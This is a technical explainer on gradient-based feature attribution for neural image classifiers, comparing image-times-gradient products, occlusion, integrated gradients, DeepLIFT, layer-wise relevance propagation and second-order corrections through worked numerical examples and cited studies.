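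Checking the end of the path takes a forward pass on the altered picture, which already gives the measured drop. One can instead calculate how far the pixel can move before any unit switches. A unit with sum z switches when the pixel has moved by |z|/|∂z/∂xᵢ|, if the change brings the sum towards zero and no other unit switches first. In the three-pixel example the sums are 3 and 1 and both derivatives are 1, so the estimate for the first pixel is exact for a decrease of up to 1. This calculation needs the derivative of every unit in the network. Lee and colleagues obtain these derivatives with one more forward pass than there are pixel values, which is about as many passes as measuring all the drops.

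The estimate is exact across a single layer in any network of this kind. For example, the image classifier InceptionV1 contains units that respond to curves of a particular orientation. Before its ReLU, such a unit's value is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, plus a bias. Setting one of those outputs to zero lowers the sum by exactly that output times its weight, which is also the estimate of its contribution when the outputs are treated as the inputs. Researchers used these products to find out why one curve unit responded to pictures they had labelled as containing no curve, and many of those pictures turned out to contain faint curves.

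The product is no longer exact once the unit's own ReLU is included. If the sum is 50 and one output of the previous layer contributes 80, setting that output to zero lowers the sum to −30. The value after the ReLU falls from 50 to 0, but the product still predicts a fall of 80. Exact contributions from the previous layer also don't give exact contributions from the pixels, because the pixels affect that layer through several more layers of ReLUs.

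### Saturation and thresholds

The function min(x, 1) rises with x until x = 1 and is flat after that. At x = 3 its slope is 0, so x times the slope is 0, but setting x to zero lowers the function by 1. The average slope between 0 and 3 is 1/3, and multiplying that by 3 gives the correct change of 1. This problem is called saturation, where a small change to a pixel no longer changes the activation even though the pixel contributes to it.

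Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) use the same function, written as 1 − ReLU(1 − x), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to argue that gradients fail a basic requirement. If an input differs from the baseline in one feature and the two outputs differ, that feature should get a nonzero contribution. A measured drop always meets this requirement, because it is the difference between the two outputs. The product violates it whenever the slope is zero at the image but its average between the baseline and the image is not. Rescaling a map of products can't correct this, because zero stays zero.

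Thresholds cause the opposite error. The unit ReLU(x − 10) stays at zero until x reaches 10, then rises with a slope of 1. At x = 11 the product is 11, but the measured drop is 1, because the output rises only between 10 and 11. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, point out that the product also jumps from 0 to 10 as x passes the threshold, while the unit's output rises gradually from zero. At x = 10.01 the product is about a thousand times the measured drop. At x = 100 the product is 100 and the measured drop is 90, so the error is only 11%.

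A unit doesn't need a large bias to have such a threshold. When only one pixel changes, the other pixels' fixed contributions to the unit's sum act as a bias. Suppose a unit is on with sum z, and one pixel contributes a positive amount p to it. Removing the pixel lowers the unit's output by p if p is smaller than z. If p is larger, the output falls only by z, because it can't go below zero. Image times gradient gives p in both cases.

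The product never underestimates the measured drop if the function's slope never decreases as the pixel value rises, as with x² and ReLU(x − 10). It never overestimates the drop if the slope never increases, as with min(x, 1).

| Activation | Pixel value | Slope at the image | Average slope | Product | Measured drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(x, 1) | 3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| ReLU(x − 10) | 11 | 1 | 1/11 | 11 | 1 |
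| x² | 3 | 6 | 3 | 18 | 9 |

For a single ReLU, the product can therefore be too high but never too low. A negative weight in a later layer reverses the sign of the error, so for a whole network the product can be too high or too low. In the three-pixel example, the first pixel's effect through the first hidden unit has a product of 8 and a measured drop of 6. Through the second hidden unit, which has a weight of −1, the product is −4 and the measured drop is −1. The two errors, +2 and −3, mostly cancel, leaving the total error of −1.

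### Pixels that keep a unit off

The backward pass sends no gradient through a ReLU that is off, but a pixel may be the reason it is off. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this in their 2016 paper with a network that has two inputs, both equal to −1. The output is 0.1, and both derivatives are zero because the network's ReLU is off. If both inputs are changed to zero, the ReLU outputs 2 and the network outputs 0.5. The inputs together therefore lower the output by 0.4, but input times gradient is zero for each of them.

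One set of weights that fits these numbers is y = ReLU(2 + x₁ + 2x₂), with an output of 0.1 + 0.2y. Setting x₁ alone to zero raises the sum inside the ReLU from −1 to 0, so the unit stays off and the measured drop is zero, matching the product. Setting x₂ alone to zero raises the sum to 1 and the output to 0.3, so the measured drop is −0.2, but the product is still zero.

Units are often off. One of the curve units in InceptionV1 has a positive sum in only 11% of cases. For most single pixels, though, a derivative of zero is the right prediction. The curve unit's sum averages about −200, and at that value removing a pixel could turn the unit on only if the pixel contributed less than −200. The errors come from units whose sums are only slightly below zero.

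If the chosen unit is itself off, one can instead explain its value before the ReLU. The derivatives of that value are generally not zero, and they show which inputs push it down. This doesn't help with off units in earlier layers.

### Gradients that differ between nearly identical images

A network computes a class score through many thousands of ReLUs, so the score's slope can change many times as one pixel's value changes. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) tracked the derivatives for one pixel while gradually adding noise to a photograph. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 and was too weak to see, and the network classified every version correctly. The derivatives for the pixel's red, green and blue values still changed considerably, even relative to the largest derivative in the picture. This result covers only one pixel of one photograph. Because the noise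 altered all pixels at once, the result also doesn't show how much the slope varies when a single pixel changes.

The gradient can change this quickly because when a unit switches on or off, every path through it enters or leaves the gradient's sum. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, calculated the effect for networks with random weights, as they are before training. They assume that any one input turns on half the units in each layer, and that half of those are also on for another typical input. A path counts for both inputs only if all its units are on for both, so the shared fraction halves with every layer. After L layers the correlation between the two gradients is 1/2ᴸ, which for ten layers is about 0.001.

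Balduzzi and colleagues also plotted the gradient of networks that take a single number as input. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually with the input, but with 24 layers it looked like white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated. Residual networks such as ResNet-50, which add the input of a block of layers to its output, are less affected. With the usual rescaling between layers, the correlation falls only in proportion to 1/√L.

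These results probably overstate the problem for single pixels. A photograph and a copy with one altered pixel share far more active units than two typical inputs do. Balduzzi and colleagues also expect the effect to weaken during training.

The number of switches along a path also matters. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* points out that, in the worst case, the number of jumps in the gradient grows exponentially with the network's depth. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, show that ordinary networks are far from this worst case. They prove that with random initial weights, the average number of linear pieces along a line grows only in proportion to the number of ReLUs. They also trained small networks on MNIST, a dataset of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, and counted the pieces along lines through the all-zero image and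 a training image. The count stayed close to the number of ReLUs throughout training.

This is still enough to put a switch very near most images. Hanin and Rolnick measured the distance to the nearest switch when all pixels may change together, and found values between about 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of ReLUs. For a network with three layers of 64 units, that is between 0.002 and 0.008.

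For each of 10,000 MNIST test digits, Lee and colleagues calculated how far any one pixel can move, up or down, without switching a ReLU. In a four-layer network with 98% accuracy, the median distance was 0.0053 and the largest was 0.0866. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is common for this dataset, the median is little more than one of the 255 steps between black and white. Setting a white pixel to zero is a change almost 200 times as large. Each digit's distance is that of its most sensitive pixel, so most pixels can move further before a ReLU switches. Even so, the estimate is unlikely to be exact for the pixels of a pen stroke.

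The network can do its task with longer distances. When Lee and colleagues trained it with an extra term that rewards stable slopes, the median distance rose tenfold, to 0.053, and the accuracy stayed at 98%. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) finds small linear regions even in normally trained networks with just one hidden layer, so depth isn't the only cause.

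The estimate can still be accurate when some units switch on or off. Each first-layer unit in Zeiler and Fergus's photograph classifier adds up 147 products. If these products were independent, with random signs and similar sizes, removing one would switch about one unit in forty. The units that switch already had sums close to zero, and the error in each one's output is smaller than the removed product. Most first-layer units therefore respond to a change in one pixel exactly as the gradient predicts. Patterns that single pixels can't change much are also more stable in later layers, but first-layer errors carry over and more units may switch there.

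The estimate becomes unreliable when the many small changes in slope add up to large fluctuations. Suppose a pixel's path consists of 100 equal stretches, and the slope on each is either −1 or 3, independently and with equal probability. The average slope will usually lie between 0.6 and 1.4, so the measured drop is close to the pixel's value. The product uses only the slope on the stretch that contains the pixel's actual value, so it is either 3 or −1 times that value and has the wrong sign half the time. Two photographs that look the same can get estimates of opposite sign for the same pixel, although their measured drops are nearly equal.

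## Removing many pixels at once

A change to an image can be large because one pixel moves a long way, or because many pixels move together, even if each moves only a little. Researchers mostly want to know about regions, such as a face or a wheel, so they add up the image-times-gradient products of all the pixels in the region:

predicted drop of a region = sum of xᵢ × ∂a/∂xᵢ over its pixels

This is the first-order approximation of the effect of setting all these pixels to zero at once. Its error has two parts:

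slope error = sum of the products − sum of the one-pixel drops

interaction error = sum of the one-pixel drops − drop of the whole region

The slope error is the sum of the one-pixel errors caused by changing slopes. The interaction error arises because the effect of removing several pixels together can differ from the sum of their separate effects. The estimate is accurate only if both errors are small or happen to cancel.

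Both parts are zero if no ReLU switches on or off as any of the region's pixels go to zero, since the network then acts as a weighted sum. Removing a larger region is more likely to switch a ReLU. By the earlier estimate for Zeiler and Fergus's classifier, removing one of a first-layer unit's 147 products would switch about one unit in forty. Under the same assumptions, removing a block of 3 by 3 pixels, which supplies 27 of the products, would switch about one in seven, and removing half the window would switch one in four.

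### Pixels that need each other

Suppose the activation is a = x₁ × x₂. At the picture (2, 3), the activation is 6 and the gradient is (3, 2), so pixel times gradient is 6 for each pixel. Each estimate is exact when only that pixel is removed, because setting either pixel to zero lowers the activation from 6 to 0. Setting both to zero also lowers it by 6, but the two estimates add up to 12.

ReLU units can behave much like products of pixels, even though ReLU networks don't multiply pixels. For example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) outputs 1 at (1, 1) and 0 if either pixel is removed. For each pixel, the product of image and gradient is 1, and removing that pixel alone lowers the output by 1. Removing both pixels also lowers the output by 1. Any unit that responds only to a complete pattern has this property, because removing one part already reduces its output to 0, so removing another part can't reduce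 it further.

The three-pixel network from the earlier sections, with the picture (4, 1, 2) and an activation of 5, shows both kinds of error.

| Pixels set to zero | Sum of products | Sum of one-pixel drops | Measured drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| first and second | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| first and third | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| second and third | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| all three | 8 | 9 | 5 |

For all three pixels together, the slope error is 8 − 9 = −1 and the interaction error is 9 − 5 = 4, so the sum of the products overstates the drop by 3. This sum is closer to the actual drop than the sum of the exact one-pixel drops is, but only because the two errors have opposite signs.

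### Pixels that can replace each other

The opposite case is a = min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (2, 2). The activation is 1 and its gradient is zero, so both products are 0. Setting either pixel to zero leaves the activation at min(1, 2) = 1, so both one-pixel drops are also 0. Setting both to zero lowers the activation from 1 to 0. The product agrees exactly with one-pixel occlusion, but both methods give a score of zero to the only two pixels the activation depends on.

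Better estimates of one-pixel drops can't solve this problem, because even the exact drops don't account for redundant evidence. The problem can occur even when each pixel changes only slightly. Suppose the activation is the smaller of 1 and the sum of a thousand pixels, each with the value 0.002. The sum is 2, so setting any 500 pixels to zero doesn't lower the activation, but setting all thousand to zero lowers it by 1.

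Natural images contain a lot of redundant evidence, and not only in neighbouring pixels. For example, a network may recognise a dog from either its ears or its snout. In *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019) argue that removing one pixel at a time is not enough, because the object stays easy to identify. In principle, one would have to remove every possible combination of pixels, which they call infeasible. A 224 by 224 picture has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels, and measuring only the pairs would take about 105 days at 139 forward passes a second, the speed in the occlusion example from the first section. The number of all possible combinations has more than 15,000 digits.

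Ancona and colleagues found a likely case of redundancy in a network that classifies handwritten digits. They removed pixels one after another from an image of a zero, starting with those whose removal alone lowered the output most. At first this changed the output faster than following the ranking from integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient between the baseline and the image. After about 20 pixels, the ranking from integrated gradients had the larger effect. Unlike one-pixel occlusion, integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty area in the middle of the zero. Ancona and colleagues suggest that no single pixel there matters much, but that changing several together lowers the output. This result from one image prompted them to test the idea systematically.

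Khakzar and colleagues used the network's hidden units to find groups of pixels, since each unit responds to a pattern of many pixels. They multiplied each unit's output by the gradient with respect to that output, which estimates the effect of removing the unit, and then removed the units with the smallest absolute products all at once. This assumes that the effects of removing units add up. In ResNet-50, removing 70% of the units changed the output by 15% on average, and removing about half had no effect. Many of these units probably had an output of zero already, so removing them would change nothing. The experiment shows that one can remove many unimportant units together, but it doesn't test whether the products predict the effect of removing important ones.

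### Interactions in an expansion around the image

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods*, use a Taylor expansion to work out which effects each method includes. They expand the activation around the actual image, so they evaluate all derivatives there. With a baseline of zero and terms up to second order, the drop of a region is approximately

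sum of xᵢ × ∂a/∂xᵢ over its pixels

− ½ × sum of xᵢ² × ∂²a/∂xᵢ² over its pixels

− sum of xᵢ × xⱼ × ∂²a/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ over its pairs of pixels

The last line contains the interactions, since ∂²a/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ is the rate at which the slope for one pixel changes as another pixel changes. For x₁ × x₂ at (2, 3), this derivative is 1 and the terms add up to 12 − 0 − 6 = 6, the measured drop. Deng and colleagues define the change as the baseline minus the image, so their terms add up to the rise in the activation. Their theorems leave out the minus sign that turns this rise into a drop.

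They prove three results about this expansion:

- The image-times-gradient product is the first-order term of its pixel.
- One-pixel occlusion contains the same term plus all higher-order terms of that pixel alone. Terms that involve another pixel vanish, because the other pixels don't change.
- Patch occlusion contains all the terms of the pixels in the patch, including the interactions between them, but no interactions with pixels outside it.

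The number of interaction terms grows quickly with the size of the region. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 first-order terms but 523,776 pairs. Even if the term for each pair is tiny, the pair terms can add up to more than the first-order terms unless positive and negative ones cancel.

Deng and colleagues compared the second-order formula with measured drops on MNIST digits for small networks with sigmoid units. They report the squared error as a percentage of the squared size of the measured drops.

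| Region set to zero | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| one pixel | 0.05% | 13.17% |
| 2 by 2 pixels | 0.35% | 21.22% |
| 4 by 4 pixels | 2.00% | 35.93% |

The error grew with the size of the region in both networks. When every pixel was changed from its image value to its baseline value, the second-order formula missed the change in output by 8.4% on average in the fully connected network and by 42% in the convolutional one. A formula that includes all pairwise interactions can still be far off because it omits third and higher powers of single pixels and interactions among three or more pixels.

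They also removed square regions and measured the average squared error in predicting the change in output from the pixels' scores. Adding second-order terms to the scores reduced this error from 0.48 to 0.27 in the convolutional network with sigmoid units. In a convolutional network with softplus units, which are smooth versions of ReLUs, the error fell only from 0.84 to 0.75.

The expansion doesn't apply directly to ReLU networks, because a ReLU has no derivative at zero. To understand how such networks behave, Deng and colleagues suggest replacing each ReLU with a softplus unit, ln(1 + eᶻ). All the derivatives then exist, but the series may still fail to converge. Around a sum z, the series for softplus converges only for changes smaller than √(z² + π²). For sharper versions of softplus, which resemble a ReLU more closely, this limit approaches |z|, the distance from z to the point where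 the ReLU switches. In the example min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (2, 2), all derivatives at the image are zero, so adding more terms doesn't help.

### Interactions in an expansion around the baseline

*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021), a longer version of the analysis, still expands the activation around the image and lists one-pixel occlusion among the methods "without interaction". *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) analyzes occlusion by expanding around the baseline, and concludes that one-pixel occlusion includes every interaction that involves the pixel. Both statements are correct because the expansions are around different points.

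For x₁ × x₂ at (2, 3), the two expansions divide the same drops differently.

| | Expanded around the image (2, 3) | Expanded around the baseline (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| first pixel alone | 6 | 0 |
| second pixel alone | 6 | 0 |
| interaction | −6 | 6 |
| drop when the first pixel goes to zero | 6 | 0 + 6 = 6 |
| drop when both go to zero | 6 + 6 − 6 = 6 | 0 + 0 + 6 = 6 |

In an expansion around the image, the interaction between two pixels is a correction that appears only when both change. If the activation is expanded around the baseline instead, the interaction is the extra activation that the pixels produce together, which is lost when either is removed. One-pixel occlusion therefore includes the whole interaction in each pixel's drop, so the sum of the two drops counts it twice.

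Deng and colleagues give an example in which a scene's score for "study room" is 3 × book + 2 × desk × lamp × book, where each object is 1 if present and 0 if absent. With all three present, the score is 3 + 2 = 5. Removing only the book lowers the score by 5, and removing only the desk or only the lamp lowers it by 2, so the three drops add up to 9. This sum counts the book's own effect of 3 once and the three-object interaction of 2 three times. In general, adding up the drops from one-pixel occlusion counts an interaction among k pixels k times.

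The interactions in the baseline expansion don't require derivatives. Deng and colleagues prove that they equal the Harsanyi dividend, a quantity from game theory that one can calculate from the network's outputs alone. For two pixels it is

interaction = a(both present) − a(only the first) − a(only the second) + a(neither)

This also works for ReLU networks. For min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (2, 2), the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Each pixel alone would raise the activation from 0 to 1, but the interaction cancels this effect, so removing just one pixel causes no drop. The interaction is negative here because the pixels provide the same evidence. It is positive for x₁ × x₂ because both pixels must be present to raise the activation.

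The change of expansion point also changed Deng and colleagues' criticism of one-pixel occlusion. In 2020 they said it ignored interactions between pixels, and in 2023 they said it counted them repeatedly. Both criticisms concern using occlusion to divide an activation among the pixels. Occlusion still measures exactly how the activation changes when one pixel is set to zero.

The 2023 paper still expands the image-times-gradient product around the image, so the product isn't one of the terms in the baseline expansion. For x₁ × x₂, the first derivatives at the baseline (0, 0) are zero, so the first-order terms there are zero too, although both image-times-gradient products are 6. We therefore can't compare image times gradient with occlusion by the share of the baseline interactions each method includes.

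### Sensitivity-n

Ancona and colleagues define a property called Sensitivity-n to describe when scores for single pixels also hold for groups. A method satisfies it if, for every set of n pixels, the scores add up to the measured drop from removing that set. One-pixel occlusion satisfies Sensitivity-1 by definition. If n is the number of pixels in the picture, all the scores must add up to the drop from removing everything, a property other authors call completeness.

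A method that gives each pixel one score can't satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n if pixels interact. For x₁ × x₂ at (2, 3), Sensitivity-1 requires scores of 6 and 6, while Sensitivity-2 requires scores that add up to 6. For min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (2, 2), the scores would have to be 0 and 0 but add up to 1. In a picture with three pixels, three scores are also too few to describe the seven drops, one for each set of pixels that could be removed.

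Ancona and colleagues consider five methods: the product, one-pixel occlusion, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and a form of layer-wise relevance propagation. They conclude that all five satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n only if the network behaves linearly on the task, and that the methods then give identical scores.

The proof is wrong that every nonlinear activation has two features whose joint drop differs from the sum of their separate drops. For example, x₁² + x₂² is nonlinear, but its pixels don't interact. At (3, 1), removing each pixel alone lowers the activation by 9 and 1, and removing both lowers it by 10, so one-pixel occlusion satisfies Sensitivity-n for every n. Multiplying each pixel by its gradient gives 18 and 2, so the product fails even at n = 1. The result still holds for the five methods as a group in this example, but to satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n, one-pixel occlusion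 needs only the absence of interactions, while the product also needs a constant slope.

### Why the products need not add up to the activation

In the three-pixel example, the products are 4, 2 and 2, which add up to 8, but the activation is 5. While the ReLUs keep their states, the activation is x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ − 3, and the products include only the terms with pixels in them. They leave out the −3, which comes from the biases. The first hidden unit has a bias of −2 and a weight of 2 in the activation, so its bias contributes −4. The second has a bias of −1 and a weight of −1, so its bias contributes 1.

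The same holds for any ReLU network:

activation = sum of xᵢ × ∂a/∂xᵢ over all pixels + sum of b × ∂a/∂b over all biases

With the ReLU states fixed, the activation is a sum over paths through the network, each starting at a pixel or a bias. The paths from each pixel or bias add up to its value times its derivative. The backward pass already computes the bias derivatives, which are 2 and −1 here. The biases contribute −4 and 1, which match their shares in the earlier layer-wise relevance propagation example. FullGrad, a method Khakzar and colleagues mention, uses the hidden biases and their gradients as part of the explanation.

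If all biases are zero, the products add up to the activation exactly. The earlier network a = 2u + v has no biases, and at the picture (4, 3, 1) its products are 8, −3 and −2, which add up to the activation of 3. An all-zero picture gives an activation of 0, so removing the whole picture lowers the activation by 3, which matches the sum of the products. They match because fading all pixels by the same factor shrinks every sum in the network by that factor, so no ReLU switches before the picture reaches zero. The measured one-pixel drops are 2, −5 and −2, which add up to −5. A correct total therefore doesn't show that the individual estimates are accurate, since the first pixel's product is four times its measured drop.

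With biases, the products can be wrong even about the total effect of removing every pixel. In the three-pixel network, the formula x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ − 3 gives −3 for an all-zero picture, so the products predict that the activation falls by 8, from 5 to −3. It actually falls only to 0, because both ReLUs are off for that picture.

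## Estimates that use more than the slope at the image

The image-times-gradient product is inaccurate when the slope at the image differs from the slopes between the image and the baseline. Several methods therefore average the gradient over many pictures, compare each unit's output with its output on the baseline, or add second derivatives. These methods don't all estimate the same quantity, and some give estimates that are further than the product from the drop in activation measured when a single pixel is set to its baseline value.

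### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues average the gradient along a straight line from the baseline picture b to the actual picture x:

integrated gradient of pixel i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × (average of ∂a/∂xᵢ over the pictures b + α(x − b), for α from 0 to 1)

With a black baseline, the photograph fades in as α rises. In the redundancy example min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (2, 2), the product and one-pixel occlusion both give zero for each pixel. Along the line from (0, 0) to (2, 2), the two pixels add up to 4α, so the slope for each is 1 until α = 1/4 and 0 after that. The average slope is 1/4, and multiplying by the pixel value of 2 gives 0.5 for each pixel.

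The two scores add up to 1, which is the drop in the activation when both pixels go to zero. Integrated gradients always add up to a(x) − a(b), a property called completeness, because they integrate the activation's rate of change along the line and divide the result among the pixels.

Integrated gradients and the exact formula for the measured drop of pixel i both multiply the pixel by an average slope. The exact formula averages the slope as pixel i alone changes, while integrated gradients average it as all the pixels change together. If the pixels don't interact, the slope for one pixel doesn't depend on the others, so the two averages are the same and integrated gradients give the exact one-pixel drops. If the pixels do interact, the averages can differ. The table shows the scores for each pixel in turn, with a baseline of zero. The last two rows are for the three-pixel network with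 an activation of 5 and the earlier network without biases.

| Activation and picture | Product | Integrated gradients | Measured one-pixel drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁² + x₂² at (3, 1) | 18, 2 | 9, 1 | 9, 1 |
| x₁ × x₂ at (2, 3) | 6, 6 | 3, 3 | 6, 6 |
| min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (2, 2) | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 2h₁ − h₂ at (4, 1, 2) | 4, 2, 2 | 2.8, 1.2, 1 | 5, 2, 2 |
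| 2u + v at (4, 3, 1) | 8, −3, −2 | 8, −3, −2 | 2, −5, −2 |

Integrated gradients match the measured drops better than the product does only in the first row. They do worse than the product in the second, third and fifth rows because they divide the total change in activation among the pixels, and the one-pixel drops don't add up to that total. They are better than the product for dividing up the activation, but poor at predicting the effect of setting a single pixel to zero.

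The straight line is also only one of many possible paths. For min(1, x₁ + x₂), another path raises the first pixel from 0 to 2 and then raises the second. The activation reaches 1 while the first pixel is changing, so the first pixel gets a score of 1 and the second gets 0. The last pixel to change always gets exactly its measured drop, because all the others already have their actual values. Only one pixel can be last on each path, so finding every pixel's drop this way requires a separate path for each pixel and takes at least as much computation as occlusion.

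The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff, averages each pixel's contribution over every order in which the pixels could move. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), it gives each pixel 0.5, while integrated gradients give 1 and 0. Neither result matches the measured drop of 1 for each pixel. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

They justify the straight line with axioms, arguing that no other single path always gives equal scores to two pixels that play identical roles. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and prove new versions for a restricted class of methods. Their axioms include completeness, which requires the scores to add up to the total change in the activation.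 The scores therefore can't all match the one-pixel drops when those drops don't add up to the same total, so the proofs give no reason to expect accurate one-pixel estimates. Changing the path doesn't remove this conflict because, as *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes, all path methods satisfy completeness.

In practice, one averages the gradient over m evenly spaced pictures on the line, which takes m forward and m backward passes. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum of the scores within 5% of the total change, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) compared shorter runs with a 300-step run on AlexNet, an early photograph classifier, and found 128 steps sufficient. For min(1, x₁ + x₂), ten steps give each pixel 0.4 and fifty give 0.48. Comparing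 the sum of the scores with a(x) − a(b) shows whether m is large enough.

Sundararajan and colleagues compared maps of integrated gradients by eye with maps of image times gradient, and judged that integrated gradients better reflect the distinctive features of each photograph. They avoided removal tests because the score may drop only because the altered picture is unlike the training images.

### DeepLIFT

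DeepLIFT gets an average slope without computing gradients at many pictures. It runs the network once on the baseline and once on the actual picture, and records the sum inside each unit, z̄ for the baseline and z for the picture. For a unit that applies the function f, the backward pass then uses

average slope of the unit = (f(z) − f(z̄)) / (z − z̄)

in place of the slope at z. The rest of the backward pass stays the same, and the result for each pixel is multiplied by xᵢ − bᵢ. This describes the version with the Rescale rule, in the form that Ancona and colleagues derived. The baseline run can serve for every picture, so each new picture takes one forward and one backward pass.

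The function min(1, x₁ + x₂) equals 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). The sum inside the ReLU is 1 at the baseline and −3 at (2, 2), so the ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0 and its average slope is (0 − 1)/(−3 − 1) = 1/4. Each pixel gets 2 × 1/4 = 0.5, as with integrated gradients. In the threshold example, ReLU(x − 10) at x = 11, the average slope is 1/11, so the score is 11 × 1/11 = 1, which matches the measured drop, while image times gradient gave 11.

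In a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients always give the same scores. Each hidden unit's sum changes at a constant rate as the picture moves along the straight line, so the unit's average slope along the line equals the ratio that DeepLIFT uses. DeepLIFT therefore has the same scores and errors as integrated gradients in the last four rows of the table.

In deeper networks the two can differ. A path through several units contributes the product of their slopes, and the average of a product is generally not the product of the averages. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with two networks that give the same output for every input:

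f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

At (3, 1), f and g both output 1. In f, the input to the outer ReLU rises from −1 at the baseline to 1, so the outer ReLU's average slope is 1/2, and the inner ReLUs both have slope 1. In g, the outer ReLU has slope 1, but the inner ReLU applied to x₁ − 1 has an average slope of 2/3.

| Method | First pixel | Second pixel |
|---|---|---|
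| Measured one-pixel drop | 1 | −1 |
| Product, f or g | 3 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients, f or g | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT on f | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT on g | 2 | −1 |

The networks f and g give the same outputs, so the measured drops are the same for both. DeepLIFT gives the two networks different scores because it depends on how each one computes its outputs, so its scores can't be right for both.

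Shrikumar and colleagues also point out that, for min(x₁, x₂), the Rescale rule gives the whole score to the smaller pixel, although both matter. They added a second rule, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative contributions separately and comes closer to the Shapley values. At (1, 3) the Shapley values are 0.5 and 0.5, so even a perfect approximation would give each pixel half of its measured drop.

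Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT is faster than integrated gradients and usually approximates it well, but not in networks that multiply units together, such as gated recurrent networks. The function x₁ × x₂ has no ReLU whose slope DeepLIFT could change, so at (2, 3) DeepLIFT gives each input a score of 6, the same as image times gradient. These scores violate completeness, which DeepLIFT is designed to satisfy, but each correctly gives the drop in output when that input alone is set to zero.

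### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation gave the same scores as the product in the earlier three-pixel example. Its basic version follows the epsilon rule, in which a unit with sum z and relevance R (its share of the activation) passes to its j-th input

R × wⱼxⱼ / (z + ε × sign of z)

Here wⱼ is the weight, xⱼ is the input, and ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. The sum z includes the bias. Ancona and colleagues extend the earlier cancellation argument to units of any kind, ignoring ε. Suppose a unit's relevance is its output f(z) times some number D. The unit then passes its j-th input f(z) × D × wⱼxⱼ / z, which equals xⱼ × (wⱼ × f(z)/z × D). The total that the input receives is xⱼ times a modified derivative, in which f(z)/z replaces each unit's slope. The chosen unit's relevance has this form with D = 1, so the relevance in every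 layer below has it too, down to the pixels.

For a ReLU, f(z)/z is z/z = 1 if z is positive and 0/z = 0 if z is negative. These are the ReLU's slopes, so the modified derivative is the true gradient, and in a ReLU network the method gives each pixel the same score as image times gradient.

The result is different for other units. For tanh, an S-shaped function that passes through zero, f(z)/z is the average slope between 0 and z. At z = 3 this is 0.33, while the slope at 3 is only 0.01, so the rule corrects for saturation. The sigmoid function equals 0.5 at z = 0, so f(z)/z becomes very large for small z. At z = 0.1 it is 5.2, although the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that the method fails to give meaningful scores in sigmoid networks.

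Sundararajan and colleagues say that relevance propagation, like DeepLIFT, gives different scores for f and g. This is true if the biases receive no share of the relevance. The version that counts biases in the sum gives (3, −1) for both networks, because it equals the product.

In a ReLU network without biases and with a baseline of zero, all four methods give the same scores. Every unit's sum is zero at the baseline, so DeepLIFT's average slope is also f(z)/z. The gradient is constant along the straight line from the baseline to the image, so integrated gradients also equal the product. Their agreement is not evidence that the scores are close to the measured drops, as the example 2u + v shows.

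### Adding the second derivative

A more direct correction keeps the second-order term of the earlier Taylor expansion, which for a single pixel gives

predicted drop of pixel i = xᵢ × ∂a/∂xᵢ − ½ × xᵢ² × ∂²a/∂xᵢ²

This formula estimates the one-pixel drop, which integrated gradients does not. For x² at x = 3, it gives 18 − ½ × 9 × 2 = 9, the exact value. For x³ at x = 1, the measured drop is 1, while the product gives 3 and the formula gives 3 − 3 = 0. The correction reduces the size of the error from 2 to 1 but overshoots because it ignores the third derivative.

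In a ReLU network, the second-order correction doesn't change the estimate for a class score, because the score's second derivatives are zero except where a ReLU switches on or off.

Curvature does appear if one explains a probability or a loss instead of a score. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, studied the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. They derived an exact formula for its second derivatives in ReLU networks. For a single pixel value it reduces to

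∂²loss/∂xᵢ² = Σ p × g² − (Σ p × g)²

where the sums run over the classes, p is the probability of a class, and g is the derivative of its score with respect to the pixel value. This is the variance of the derivative g across the classes, with each class weighted by its probability. It is close to zero when one class has nearly all the probability, and can be large when the network hesitates between classes for which the pixel has different effects.

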